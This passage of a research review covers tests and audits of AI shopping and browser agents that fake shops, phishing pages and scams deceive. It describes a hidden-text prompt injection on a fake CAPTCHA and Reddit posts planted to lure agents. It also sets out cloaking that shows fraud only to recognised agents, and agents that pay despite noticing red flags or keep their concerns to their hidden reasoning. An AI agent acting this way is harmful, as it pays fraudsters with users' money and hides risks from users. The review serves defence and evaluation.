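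Giving the agents more choice didn't help either. When the number of search results in the larger restaurant market rose from three to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see, so they made little use of the extra information, although an agent could in principle read every review of every shop.

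These results show how agents respond to a seller's claims in a marketplace, but not how much a fake website gains from its reviews. Wu and colleagues tested this more directly in ScamWorld by removing the false trust signals from fake sites and checking whether agents still bought.

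## Tests of real AI browsers and shopping assistants

In August 2025, the security company Guardio tested Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity with a built-in agent that can click, fill in forms and pay. Guardio chose Comet because it was then the only publicly available browser whose agent carried out whole tasks on its own. Comet's agent had a browser and a saved card, unlike the agents in Magentic Marketplace, which shopped in a simulation. Guardio's *Scamlexity* describes three tests.

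### Comet at a fake Walmart

Guardio made a fake Walmart shop in about ten seconds with a single prompt to Lovable. The shop had realistic product listings and a working checkout. The researchers assumed that an advert, a spam email or a manipulated search result had already brought the user there. They opened the shop in Comet and told the agent to buy an Apple Watch.

Comet read the page's HTML to find the right buttons and put a watch in the basket. At the checkout, it filled in the address and card details saved in the browser and placed the order without asking the user to confirm. A browser normally offers a saved password only on the site where the user saved it, but it offers a saved card at almost any checkout, so the wrong web address didn't stop Comet from filling in the card details.

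Comet did not always pay. In some runs it refused on suspicion of fraud, and in others it stopped and asked the user to complete the checkout by hand. Guardio gives no counts, so the test shows that Comet could pay a fake shop but not how often it did.

### The email from the bank

The second test used a real phishing page. Guardio posed as an investment manager at the bank Wells Fargo and sent an email from a new ProtonMail address. The email linked to a fake Wells Fargo login page that had been online for several days. Comet, which can manage a user's inbox, marked the email as a task from the bank and opened the link without checking the address. It then treated the login page as genuine, asked the user to enter their login details and helped fill in the form. Guardio does not say how many times it ran this test.

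Google's Safe Browsing blocklist was active in Comet but blocked neither site. Missing the fake Walmart shop was hardly a failure, since Guardio had just built it and nobody had reported it. The Wells Fargo page is better evidence against relying on blocklists, because it was a criminal's page that had gone unlisted for days. Guardio recommends giving agents the checks that browsers already run for people, including address reputation checks, but a reputation check might have missed the Wells Fargo page too.

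Guardio's tests do not fully support its claim that a scam now has to deceive only the user's AI, not the user. In the Walmart test, the fake shop had already deceived the user, who had opened it and asked the agent to buy something there. In the Wells Fargo test, the user still had to supply the password. Comet did give the user fewer chances to notice the fraud, because the user never looked at the email's sender or went through the checkout.

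The third test was a prompt injection. Hidden text on a fake CAPTCHA page told Comet it could solve the puzzle for its user by clicking a button. The click downloaded a file, which was harmless in the demonstration. Without the hidden text, the page would have been an ordinary CAPTCHA, which Comet should have handed to the user.

### One early product

Guardio sells protection against scams, and its demonstration covers one early product, Perplexity's Comet, as it worked in August 2025. Perplexity may have changed the browser since then, so the results are weak evidence of how it behaves now.

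Tests of other systems suggest that the failures Guardio found in Comet were not just the faults of an immature product. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports an experiment in which nine models did Christmas shopping in 6,156 runs. The models bought a plainly fake deal in 37% of the runs, and only Claude Opus never bought it. The experiment tested a fake deal rather than a fake shop, however, and a finished browser may add confirmation steps that a bare model lacks.

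Guardio's broader worry is that scammers who find a page that deceives one popular agent can use it on everyone who has that agent. They can also test the page privately against the same agent until it works. Guardio offers only a diagram of this process, but it does not seem difficult, since anyone can install the browser. Comet's inconsistency would do little to stop scammers. If an agent paid in only one visit out of five, a shop with 1,000 agent visits would still get 200 orders. Defenders also benefit when many people use the same agent, because one update from Perplexity can protect all of Comet's users at once.

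### Links planted on trusted sites

Agents can also reach a fake site through their own web searches. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Phishing for Agents*, Ang Li and colleagues at Columbia University tested this with early agents, including Anthropic's Computer Use and MultiOn. They wrote Reddit posts that matched a likely shopping request, such as where to buy a certain pair of Air Jordan shoes in Chicago, and linked to a site the researchers controlled. They then gave the agents card details and asked where to buy the shoes. The agents searched the web, found the posts and followed the links.

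Li and colleagues suggest that agents may distrust an unknown site but tend to trust a popular one like Reddit, and wrongly extend that trust to whatever it links to. A fraudster who posts a link on Reddit benefits from its reputation without buying an old domain or an advert.

Every agent tested gave up the card details in 10 out of 10 trials. Ten trials are few, but an agent that gave them up only 75% of the time would have about a 6% chance of doing so ten times in a row, so the true rate in these conditions was probably high. The conditions favoured the attacker, however. The malicious site contained instructions aimed at the agent, so the theft itself relied on prompt injection. The result also covers only agents that had already reached the site, so it doesn't measure how often an ordinary search would lead to a planted post among all the genuine ones.

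Getting an assistant to recommend a fake product may cost very little. In August 2026, Deana Burke spent $11 and an hour creating three web pages about a deodorant that does not exist. Three weeks later, ChatGPT was recommending it, sometimes above brands with clinical trials, according to the marketing company Dataiads. One sale at the fake ALDI shop's price of $86.53 would cover Burke's spending almost eight times over. This is a single experiment, relayed by a company with an interest in the subject. Many phishing pages are gone within days, so the three-week delay makes the method much better suited to a fake shop that stays online for months.

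Many models seem to accept a fake company once it appears in search results. The marketing company Fractl placed an invented company alongside five real competitors in simulated results. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that six of nine models recommended the invented company in 94% to 100% of runs, and two did so less often or added caveats. Only Claude Fable 5, the newest model in the test, consistently left it out and explained that it could not verify the company.

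An assistant could avoid most invented companies by recommending only famous brands, but this would hurt honest small businesses. ConsumerAffairs describes another study of 11,573 AI answers in 15 industries, in which 85% of recommendations went to brands outside the top five in their industry.

### Audits of shopping answers

Auditors have also looked for cases where assistants recommend real scam sites rather than ones set up by researchers. In June 2026, the scam-checking service Ask Silver found that ChatGPT had linked to copies of the websites of two British retailers, the shoe and bag seller Russell & Bromley and the furnishings chain Dunelm. According to TechSpot's *PSA* (2026), such sites offer discounts of up to 80%, take orders, deliver nothing and steal payment details.

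Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026 and no longer has a website, although people still search for its products. An assistant asked for its shop therefore has no correct address to give, and the fake copies have no genuine site to compete with. Anna Jones of Ask Silver suggested that scammers may have "poisoned" the model behind ChatGPT by getting misleading pages into the data it relies on. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT searched the web and found the copies. Ask Silver gave examples but did not report how often this happens.

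In September 2026, Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiters, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about 151 brands and collected 6,795 answers over two rounds. About 9% of the answers contained a risky site (Antipov, 2026, *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*). The rate was 15% for Perplexity, 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini.

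Podqi's "risky" category included shops posing as a known brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned domains. These differ in harm, since a counterfeit seller may still deliver something and an abandoned domain is harmless until a fraudster takes it over. Podqi also counted answers that warned against a risky site. Of the answers that named one, 57% recommended shopping there, 34% mentioned it without comment, and 9% advised against it. About one in 20 of all answers therefore recommended a risky site.

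When ChatGPT found such a site, it warned the user more often than the other two assistants did, in 24% of its risky answers. If each assistant gave a third of those answers, ChatGPT produced about 43 of the roughly 55 warnings, and the other two together warned users in only about 3% of their risky answers.

How often the assistants linked to risky sites depended heavily on the type of question. They did so in 16% of answers to questions about international delivery and regional websites, and sometimes made up a regional shop for a brand that had none. Some of these addresses may be phantom domains. Perplexity described an unrelated site as the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were authentic. Risky links were about half as common for well-known brands as for small ones.

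A figure twice as high circulated before Black Friday, when CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) warned shoppers about the problem. Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026) reports that more than 18% of answers drew on a "fake, infringing or invalid website". This is higher than Antipov's figure for any of the three assistants, so it must come from a wider definition or a different set of answers. Neither account says how many of the sites were fraudulent rather than dead or selling counterfeits. The 9% figure is more useful because Antipov explains what it includes, but it is not a fraud rate either.

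Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* uses a narrower definition than Podqi's audit. Netcraft asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the login pages of several of the world's largest banks and retail brands. The 2,905 responses contained 20,706 links, and about 49 responses (1.7%) included malicious links. The assistants handle large brands better than small ones in Podqi's data, so the rate for small shops could well be higher. The two audits are compatible, and together they suggest that openly malicious links are much rarer than Podqi's headline figures imply.

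Podqi's rate fell from 12% to 7% between its two rounds. The rounds covered thousands of answers in total, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the drop, unless a few widely cited sites account for many of the risky answers. The assistants may have improved, or some of the sites may have disappeared. Because the rate can change this much within a month, it needs to be measured often, and an audit from September may already be out of date.

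Focal News also reports that Spokeo, a data aggregator, had found 65 shops imitating 60 brands by 15 November, far fewer than the almost 119,000 domains in the DoppelCart cluster. Spokeo counted websites and Podqi counted chatbot answers, so neither tested whether an agent would buy anything, although the headlines were about shopping agents.

A recommendation leaves the buyer a chance to check the site. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Podqi's chief executive, Trevor West, advises people to verify a site before entering card details. If an agent goes straight from the recommendation to the checkout, it has to verify the site itself.

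### Pages that only agents see

Phishing services like Tycoon use cloaking to keep automated visitors away from the fake page. A site that can recognise web agents could do the reverse, showing the fake page to agents and a harmless page to everyone else. People would not see the fake page, so it would not need to look convincing to them.

This would save the fraudster little on design, which already costs almost nothing. The bigger advantage is concealment, because neither a user checking on an agent's purchase nor an investigator following up a complaint would find anything wrong with the site. It would probably also stay off blocklists for longer.

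*Whose Agent Are You?* tests how well a website can recognise agents, to help site owners protect their content from scraping. The researchers sent each of six agents 30 times to a site they had built. They also recorded visits by 30 people and 90 visits by three conventional crawlers. They then used a classifier to try to identify each visitor from four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Visitors correctly identified | Score for recognising people | Same score without clues to the device |
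|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of requests | 85.7% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| How the encrypted connection starts | 76.7% | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Details sent with each request | 82.0% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Mouse, keyboard and page activity (no crawlers) | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The scores are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. They combine the share of human visits the classifier identified with the share of its "human" labels that were correct.

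Recognizing visitors was much harder at the start of a visit, and the classifier's average F1 score after three requests was just above 0.6. But this score is for identifying the exact visitor, and a fraudster only needs to know whether the visitor is an agent. The connections and requests of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT looked almost identical, which lowered the scores for identifying them but would not matter to someone who wanted to deceive all three. The table suggests that separating people from agents is easier than identifying the exact visitor.

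The researchers also suggest that site owners put an unimportant page first, study the visitor there, and only then choose what to show. A fraudster could do the same with a harmless front page.

These results probably overstate how well recognition would work on a real site. All 30 people used the researchers' laptop, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise that laptop. When the researchers removed the clues most closely tied to the device and its software, the score based on connections fell to 0.84, while the other scores barely changed. The test site also had only seven pages, designed to bring out differences in behaviour, and none of the agents tried to pass as a person. The six agents did not include Comet, which works inside the user's own browser. A site would probably have to recognise Comet by its behaviour alone.

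However, a fraudster can tolerate more mistakes than an honest site owner. A fraudster who mistakes an agent for a person loses one possible sale. Mistaking a security scanner for an agent is more serious, because the scanner then sees the fake page and can report it. Defenders could therefore make a scanner behave like a popular agent. It should then receive the page meant for agents, and comparing that page with the one an ordinary browser receives would expose the cloaking. The study does not report any criminals using agent recognition for cloaking.

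### Documented losses

None of these tests, audits and news reports, which run to late November 2026, documents a confirmed case of a real user losing money because a shopping agent paid a fake shop. The closest is a first-person article in Tom's Guide by someone who used ChatGPT to shop and learned "the hard way" about fake stores, but the chatbot did not pay for anything itself. One of the writer's warning signs is a store that appears only in an AI assistant's answers, which an agent could check for with one ordinary web search.

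The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that losses are rare. Fewer people probably let an agent pay than ask a chatbot where to shop, so scammers may not have had many opportunities yet. Losses could also be hard to spot. When an agent uses a saved card, the bank may see an ordinary online payment, and a victim who reports that a television never arrived may not mention that an agent ordered it.

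An estimate of total losses would need four numbers:

*L* = *N* × *a* × *d* × *v*

Here *N* is the number of purchases that people delegate to agents, *a* is the share of those purchases in which the agent reaches a fake shop, *d* is the deception rate and *v* is the average loss after refunds. In Guardio's test, *d* was above zero for Comet, and ScamWorld reports rates of 11% to 35% for the models it tested. The audits are relevant to *a* but do not measure it, because Podqi wrote its own questions and did not record whether anyone followed the links.

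Suppose people delegate a million purchases to agents and lose $86.53, the price of the fake ALDI television, each time an agent pays a fake shop. If agents reach a fake shop in 0.1% of purchases, ScamWorld's deception rates imply losses of about $9,500 to $30,000. At 5%, roughly how often Podqi's assistants recommended a risky site, the losses are about $480,000 to $1.5 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from how often agents reach a fake shop, which changes the losses fiftyfold, compared with about threefold for the range of deception rates.

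Companies that run agents could help narrow this range by recording which sites their agents pay and later comparing those sites with blocklists and customers' complaints. More demonstrations on fake shops would do little to narrow it.

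## How often agents are deceived in controlled benchmarks

Estimating losses requires knowing how often agents are deceived. Researchers can measure this by sending agents to fake sites on their own servers, where nobody loses money. ScamWorld, from November 2026, comes closest to ordinary online fraud because it rebuilds 363 scam sites that people had reported. It also includes 53 legitimate sites for comparison.

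### How ScamWorld rebuilt reported scams

Wu and colleagues started with 88,009 web addresses that victims, watchdogs and authorities had reported as scams, and added several public collections of scam pages. Scam sites disappear quickly, so they recovered only 9,152 complete pages, nearly half of them from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Removing duplicates left 7,878. Two experts sorted 3,416 of these by type of fraud, and a third settled any disagreements. An annotator then picked representative sites, keeping only one from each template or campaign.

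The selection covers 26 languages and 38 types of scam, from shops that never deliver to jobs that demand a fee, but it does not reflect how common each type is. A template that criminals have used for 900 shops counts the same as one they have used for a single shop. The overall deception rate is therefore an average over kinds of scam, and may differ from the rate for the scams an agent is likely to encounter.

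Most of the saved pages lacked a checkout, which a coding assistant could add. A harder problem was that many scams become obvious only after the victim pays, for example when the goods never arrive, and no agent could detect that in advance. Every scam site in the benchmark therefore shows a "key red flag", a visible sign of the fraud, before the agent can take the last step. About half of the saved pages already had at least part of a red flag, and the researchers added the rest based on documented frauds.

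### What counts as deception

In each run, the agent starts on the site with an ordinary request, such as buying an item or downloading a program. It receives screenshots, the address and a list of the page's elements, and can take up to 60 actions. Each task has one final action, such as making a payment or submitting a password. If the site logs this action, the run counts as deceived, whatever the agent tells the user. If the agent stops and warns the user that the site looks suspicious, the run counts as detected. A run with neither outcome counts as failed.

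The log makes the deception rate reliable. Detection is a looser measure, because a language model classifies whether the agent's message amounts to a warning, and vague suspicion counts. The model's classifications agreed closely with those of human annotators on 111 messages. Detection rates were between 65% and 81% under this definition, and between 58% and 80% when the agent had to name a specific sign of fraud.

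### Results for six models

Each model attempted each of the 377 tasks on the scam sites once, for a total of 2,262 runs. The agents took the final action in 492 of those runs, or 22%. The last two columns of the table come from separate runs, in which the researchers just asked the agent whether the site was legitimate or a scam.

| Model | Deceived | Stopped and warned the user | Completed legitimate tasks | Identified scams when asked | False alarms when asked |
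|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 79% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 79% | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 81% | 100% | 100% | 9% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 76% | 100% | 99% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 72% | 96% | 99% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 65% | 100% | 98% | 6% |

The high completion rates matter because an agent that can't finish a purchase can't pay a fake shop. Failed runs explain a little of Luna's low deception rate, since 10% of its scam runs failed, mostly because of its own limitations. Excluding those runs raises its rate only to 12%, still the lowest.

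Fake shops, which take money for goods or services that never arrive, deceived agents 31% of the time on average, ranging from 16% for Luna to 49% for DeepSeek. Both ends of this range are 40% to 45% higher than those of the range for all sites, so an estimate of losses to fake shops should use the fake-shop rates.

### Agents guard passwords better than money

The biggest contrast in ScamWorld is that agents complied with 28% of scams that asked for a payment but only 2% of those that asked for login credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. No agent submitted a password, code or recovery phrase from the user's instructions to a scam site.

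One likely reason is that a request for a password looks suspicious in itself, while a payment is often what the user asked for. In practice, the distinction could disappear, because an agent that refuses to type a card number may still pay with a card the user saved.

This pattern makes fraud against agents somewhat more expensive, because a fraudster who wants a payment instead of card details needs somewhere to receive it. A personal bank account may be enough, because agents still went ahead in 22% of runs in which the site directed the payment to a private individual.

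### The $150 deposit

In one of these runs, a rental booking site asked for a $150 deposit, payable to a private owner through Zelle, an American bank-transfer service. Under its terms, the deposit would not count towards the rental. This was the key red flag, and it was on the screen before the agent could pay.

The agent questioned the transfer to a private owner, then confirmed it. The site logged the confirmation as the final action, so the run counted as deceived. The agent already had the information it needed to avoid this. If it had stopped and told the user its concern, the run would have counted as detected.

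A security deposit that doesn't reduce the rent is a red flag here but doesn't prove fraud, since honest landlords also take such deposits and return them at the end of the lease. A bank transfer to a stranger is riskier because it is hard to reverse, and a careful assistant would at least have asked the user first.

### Noticing a scam and paying anyway

As in the rental run, the agent named a risk specific to the site before taking the final action in 220 of the 492 deceived runs (45%). In 164 of those 220 runs, the concern appeared only in the agent's reasoning, so a user who read only its messages would not have known about it.

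Some agents accepted terms that made no sense even after describing them. One site demanded a 200-rouble fee to release a 100-rouble bonus, and the agent repeated both amounts correctly and paid.

In 317 of the 354 runs where an agent went ahead despite a concern, it cited the user's request as its reason. Some agents treated a spending limit as approval for any unexpected fee below it. But in 1,230 of the 1,700 detected runs, the agent concluded that the request did not authorise the site's terms. On 105 tasks, different models named the same main concern and made opposite decisions. These are the agents' own explanations, which may not be what caused their decisions.

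After raising a concern, agents still went ahead in 23% of payment runs, but in less than 1% of runs that involved credentials, card details or wallet access.

When asked directly, agents identified 97% of the scam sites and 95% of the sites that had previously deceived them. In ordinary runs, they stopped and warned the user only 75% of the time. The models that were best at answering the direct question were not the safest. DeepSeek identified 98% of the scams but had the highest deception rate, while Haiku identified the fewest and had one of the lowest deception rates.

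The comparison makes the agents look somewhat better than they are, because asking about scams prompts them to look for one. On a sample of 80 sites, every model pointed out fake reviews, seals or similar signals on nearly all of them, but named the actual fraud, meaning how the site would take the user's money, on only a third to a half. An agent needs that information to decide whether to pay.

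### A warning helped, fake reviews did not

Wu and colleagues repeated the tasks with three of the models (Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen), changing one thing at a time. The biggest effect came from adding a one-sentence reminder that some sites might be fraudulent and that the agent should check before paying or giving out details. The deception rate fell by 24 percentage points, and on payment tasks it fell from 34% to 2%.

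In 132 runs, the agent named a risk but was still deceived. Adding the warning turned 130 of these into detections. Those agents apparently had enough information and needed only a reason to act on it. The warning also reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed by 3 percentage points, a loss of five tasks out of 159, four of them with Qwen. Whether the warning is worth that loss depends on how often agents encounter scams.

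Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible had almost no net effect. Agents detected the deception in 77 runs where they had been deceived without the warning, but the reverse happened in 61 runs.

Removing the fake trust signals, such as invented reviews, seals and team pages, raised deception by 5 points, though the difference could be due to chance. The agents often cited these signals as evidence of fraud, so crude ones may have made them more suspicious. Filling a fake shop with generated reviews may therefore not help a fraudster deceive agents like these. More careful fakes might work better, and the experiment does not cover reviews on an established marketplace like Amazon.

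The agents made little effort to investigate. Two models, Kimi and Qwen, never consulted any of the other websites they were allowed to use, which included a search engine and several site-checking services. Deceived agents typically took the final action two steps after the red flag appeared.

Checking a site's other pages could expose the deception. One agent, buying an online course advertised as a single payment, followed the small print to the full terms, found a subscription of $29 a month, and stopped. But agents opened an About, terms, reviews or contact page in only 88 of the 1,700 detected runs. In more than half of the 1,700, they stopped without going to any other page.

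### A few sites caused most of the deception

Of the 363 scam sites, 186 deceived none of the models and 13 deceived all six. The fifth of sites that deceived models most often accounted for 67% of the deceived runs, which implies that roughly 73% of runs on those sites ended in deception. This rate slightly overstates how often the same sites would deceive models in a new test, because some of them ranked among the worst by chance.

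Sites that asked for money had about ten times the odds of deceiving an agent. The odds more than doubled when a site used a plausible address under its own brand instead of one imitating a famous brand. It made no difference whether the first warning sign appeared at the checkout or earlier. The most successful sites mostly looked like ordinary businesses asking for a routine payment.

Five of the six models invested the user's $200 on a site that promised a return of 8,000% after 450 days and displayed a fake endorsement by Elon Musk.

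The success rate of the best design matters more to a fraudster than the 22% average, because a fraudster who can test pages privately will abandon designs like the 186 that failed and copy the 13 that always worked. Registering a plausible invented brand name costs no more than registering a lookalike of a real one.

### How far the ScamWorld rates apply

The six models are small or mid-sized, so the results do not show how the largest current models behave. Manic's Christmas-shopping experiment gives some reason to expect the largest models to do better, since only Claude Opus never bought the fake deal. The agents also ran in a simple research program without the confirmation steps that a commercial browser may add.

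The visible red flags probably make the benchmark easier than real life. On a fake shop outside the benchmark, a low price may be the only warning sign, so an agent would have less reason to stop. The legitimate sites may also have been too easy to recognize, because some kinds of fake trust signal appeared only on the scam sites. In nearly half of the runs where the agent detected the scam, it stopped before the decisive evidence was on the screen. An agent that stops this early might also reject honest shops with clumsy seals or gushing reviews. The benchmark's 53 legitimate sites are a weak test of that because they are well made.

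Some agents generated text suggesting that they might be in a test, including Gemini in 70% of its runs. Excluding all such runs changed the models' deception and detection rates by at most 8 percentage points, which doesn't alter the overall pattern but could change the ranking of models with similar scores.

Without a human comparison group, the results don't show whether delegating to these agents makes users less safe. If people would have paid on 40% of the same sites, delegating even to DeepSeek would make them safer.

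### Personal data on 91 fake sites

ScamWorld's agents rarely gave away secrets, but in *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026) found that older models often did. They gave each agent a user's personal details, including a US social security number, a payment card and a password, and had the agent visit 91 fake sites. With no advice about privacy, agents sent some of the most sensitive data to the attacker in 73% of sessions. The rates were 54.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 61% for GPT-5 mini, 82.3% for Llama 4 Scout and 93.1% for Gemini 3 Flash.

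Newer models may be more careful, but the tests also differed. Some of the 91 sites contained prompt injections, and the agents had a full set of personal details to enter into forms. Running ScamWorld's models on these sites would show how much of the difference comes from progress in the models.

The study's control is hard to interpret. Roy and colleagues report that the agents leaked nothing on ten harmless sites that asked for the same information for legitimate reasons. But they define a leak as sensitive data reaching an attacker, and a harmless site has no attacker. If the 0% leak rate follows from that definition, it shows nothing about the agents. If it means the agents refused to fill in legitimate forms, they failed at their job. ScamWorld's completion rate is a better control because it shows the agents could do the honest version of the task.

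Advice in the prompt helped less than in ScamWorld. The rate fell from 73% to 62% with a one-line privacy reminder, to 52% with a phishing checklist, and to 49% with an instruction to stop and reflect before submitting anything. None of these had much effect on Llama. Before the experiment, the researchers decided that a reduction of 30 percentage points would disprove their claim that prompts are not enough. The largest reduction was 23.3 points. ScamWorld's result is therefore not enough to show that a one-sentence warning works in general.

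Under the strictest advice, agents sent sensitive data in 35.9% of sessions in which they had voiced suspicion and 66.1% of those in which they had not. The 30.2-point difference is a sign that suspicion helped, or at least went along with safer behaviour. The researchers' web page presents this difference as the failure of suspicion to stop the agent, but that failure occurred only in the 35.9% of sessions where agents voiced suspicion and still sent the data. Together with the overall rate of 49.4%, the two rates imply that agents voiced suspicion in about 55% of sessions.

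Some of that suspicion came too late to help. Llama submitted the social security number and card details before it wrote that it strongly suspected a scam. If the study counted many remarks like this, 35.9% overstates how often agents noticed the danger before going ahead. ScamWorld's 45% is better evidence here because it counts only risks that the agent named before the final action.

Most of the fake sites came in pairs that differed in one design choice. Neither adding urgency, such as a countdown, nor replacing a form with a chat had a clear effect. Roy and colleagues suggest that a countdown, a traditional trick of fake shops, does not make an agent feel rushed.

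### Lures in pop-ups and forms

Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested individual lures instead of whole scams in *When Bots Take the Bait*. They combined five lures, such as a forged official notice or a promised reward, with four harmful requests: to grant a permission, download a file, reveal personal data or reveal highly sensitive data. They created 500 tasks by varying the setting and how well the request fitted the user's task. The lure typically appeared in a pop-up or an extra form field. Five open-source agents, all running on GPT-4o, did what the attacker wanted in 67.5% of runs.

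GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the overall rate is poor evidence about current agents. The differences between tasks are more useful and show that, as in ScamWorld, agents were most vulnerable when the harmful action looked like part of the user's task. When the lure contradicted facts the agent already had, it succeeded in 81% of runs if the harmful request matched the user's task, and in 53% if the request conflicted with the task. In a smaller test, the agent was registering for a course when the page asked for further steps. It complied in 78% of runs when the page described the steps as necessary for that course, and in 48% when the page named a different course.

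Official-sounding language also helped the attacker. Removing words like "government" and "bank" from the forged notices reduced their success by 14.3%.

The lures succeeded somewhat less often on copies of 26 real websites than on the simplified test pages, mainly because the agents got lost or crashed. Wu, Hong and colleagues rightly don't treat these failures as better security. In runs that ended in compliance or refusal, the agents still complied more than 70% of the time.

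### Judging an address without opening it

*MalURLBench* tests the earlier decision of whether to open a link. It contains 61,845 addresses that combine real malicious domains with reassuring text, such as a claim that the site is a popular delivery service. A model reads a friendly message recommending the link and judges whether to accept it, without visiting the page. Acceptance rates ranged from 32.9% to 99.9% across 12 older models. Reassuring descriptions succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for imitations of well-known addresses.

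These figures do not estimate how often an ordinary disguised link would succeed. When a group of disguises fooled a model less than 10% of the time, the researchers had another model rewrite them until they worked better. The rewriting raised average acceptance for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 14.1% to 32.9%, the lowest final rate of any model. The main test also has no legitimate addresses, so a model that rejected every link would get a perfect score.

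A model that accepts a bad address may still refuse to pay on the page it leads to. ScamWorld's agents relied mostly on the pages' content, and only 3.2% of their warnings cited the address alone.

### Whether stronger models do better

Legitimate companies also use manipulative designs, which researchers call dark patterns, such as a paid extra that is already ticked or a pop-up that makes the option to refuse hard to find. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested agents on 700 tasks with such designs. On the 600 tasks with generated sites, the designs worked on agents in 60% to 79% of runs, compared with 31% for people. Larger models seemed to do worse. The designs' success rate rose from 38.5% for the smallest version of Qwen2.5-VL to 73.7% for the largest. More reasoning also raised the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but made no difference for OpenAI's o3. In one example, Gemini dismissed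 a pop-up for an air fryer as marketing when it could reason only briefly, but when it could reason for longer, it closed the pop-up and later treated it as a sign that the product was good.

Much of this trend probably reflects weak agents failing before they reach the trap. The smallest Qwen model completed only 11.7% of its tasks, so in at least half of its runs it neither succeeded nor fell for the design. Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined such failures directly in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, using a set of test sites called TrickyArena. Their six agents fell for a single manipulative design 41% of the time on average. Skyvern and Browser Use, two of the most capable, did so in about 70% of runs. Agent-E did so in only 12%, but in two thirds of its runs it neither fell for the design nor completed the task. The researchers watched 50 recordings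 of weaker agents failing in this way and found that most of the agents had got stuck or given up early.

Among models that can do the tasks, more capable ones are not clearly deceived more often. In DECEPTICON, GPT-5 was deceived slightly less often than GPT-4o (70.8% against 78.5%). *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) compared five agents with 29 people on 313 tasks across 55 live websites, and found that both had trouble with preselected options, tricky wording and hidden information. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (Shi, Fang and Chen, 2026) used a tool called WebDecept to test seven patterns, including adverts and redirects to other domains. It found that agents were highly susceptible to several of them, and that instructions often failed to protect the agents. The models in ScamWorld already complete nearly every legitimate task, so greater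 ability can no longer expose them to many more traps. It could still improve their judgement, but testing that would require small and large models from the same maker.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

| Benchmark | What counts as a failure | Models | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Taking the final action on a rebuilt scam site | Six small or mid-sized models from 2026 | 11% to 35% |
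| Roy and colleagues | Sending highly sensitive data to an attacker | Four models from 2025 | 54% to 93% |
| Wu, Hong and colleagues | Doing what a lure asks | GPT-4o in five agents | 63% to 72% |
| *MalURLBench* | Accepting a disguised address | 12 older models | 33% to 99.9% |
| Cuvin and colleagues | Falling for a manipulative design | Six agents with models from 2024 and 2025 | 60% to 79% |
| Ersoy and colleagues | Falling for a manipulative design | GPT-4o in six agents | 12% to 72% |

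This table does not show that disguised addresses are more dangerous than scam shops, or that agents have improved since 2025. Agent-E running on GPT-4o, which appears in two rows, failed in 70.6% of runs in *When Bots Take the Bait*, one of the highest rates there, and in 12.1% in TrickyArena, the lowest there. This is probably because the simplified pages in *When Bots Take the Bait* put the lure directly in its path, while in TrickyArena it often failed the longer tasks before reaching the lure.

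Benchmarks can also use similar names for different tests. Fake social proof, such as an invented claim that many people are buying a product, worked on agents in 60% to 94% of the relevant runs in DECEPTICON, but agents in SusBench avoided it more than 85% of the time. The two benchmarks used different designs, websites and models, so their results don't contradict each other, but neither gives a general rate for fake social proof.

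Even within one benchmark, the overall rate depends on which scams the researchers include. Based on ScamWorld's results, the same agents would have an overall rate of 28% on a test with only payment scams, 15% on an equal mix of payment scams and requests for secrets, and 2% on a test with only requests for secrets. For a user who wants an agent to shop, the most relevant published figure is the rate for shops that never deliver, and it applies only to the models and sites that Wu and colleagues tested.

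## What checking costs and when it pays

Companies that run web agents have to decide how thoroughly an agent should check a site before paying. That depends on how often fake sites deceive agents, how often agents reach those sites, how much users lose there, and how much legitimate business the checks turn away.

### Break-even for the fake and for the check

A fake site makes money when

*N* × *s* × *g* > *C*

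Here *N* is the number of visits, *s* is the share of visits that succeed for the operator, *g* is the gain from each success, and *C* is the total cost of the site, including adverts.

A check is worth making when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *w*

On the left, *p* is the share of visited sites that are fake, *d* is the reduction in the deception rate, and *L* is the user's loss when the agent is deceived. On the right, *c* is the cost of the check, *f* is the share of tasks on genuine sites that the check wrongly stops, and *w* is the value of a task.

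Suppose a shop like the fake ALDI costs $100 to set up and takes $86.53 per order. In ScamWorld, a one-sentence warning cut deception on payment tasks from 34% to 2%. At those rates, the shop would take an average of $29.42 per agent visit without the warning and recover its setup cost by the fourth visit. With the warning, it would take $1.73 per visit and need 58 visits.

A shop that gets visitors for free could still manage 58. But if the operator pays $2 per click for adverts, the shop now loses money on every visit, however cheap its pages were to build. Better checking therefore does the most damage to frauds that pay for visitors.

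### When a one-sentence warning pays

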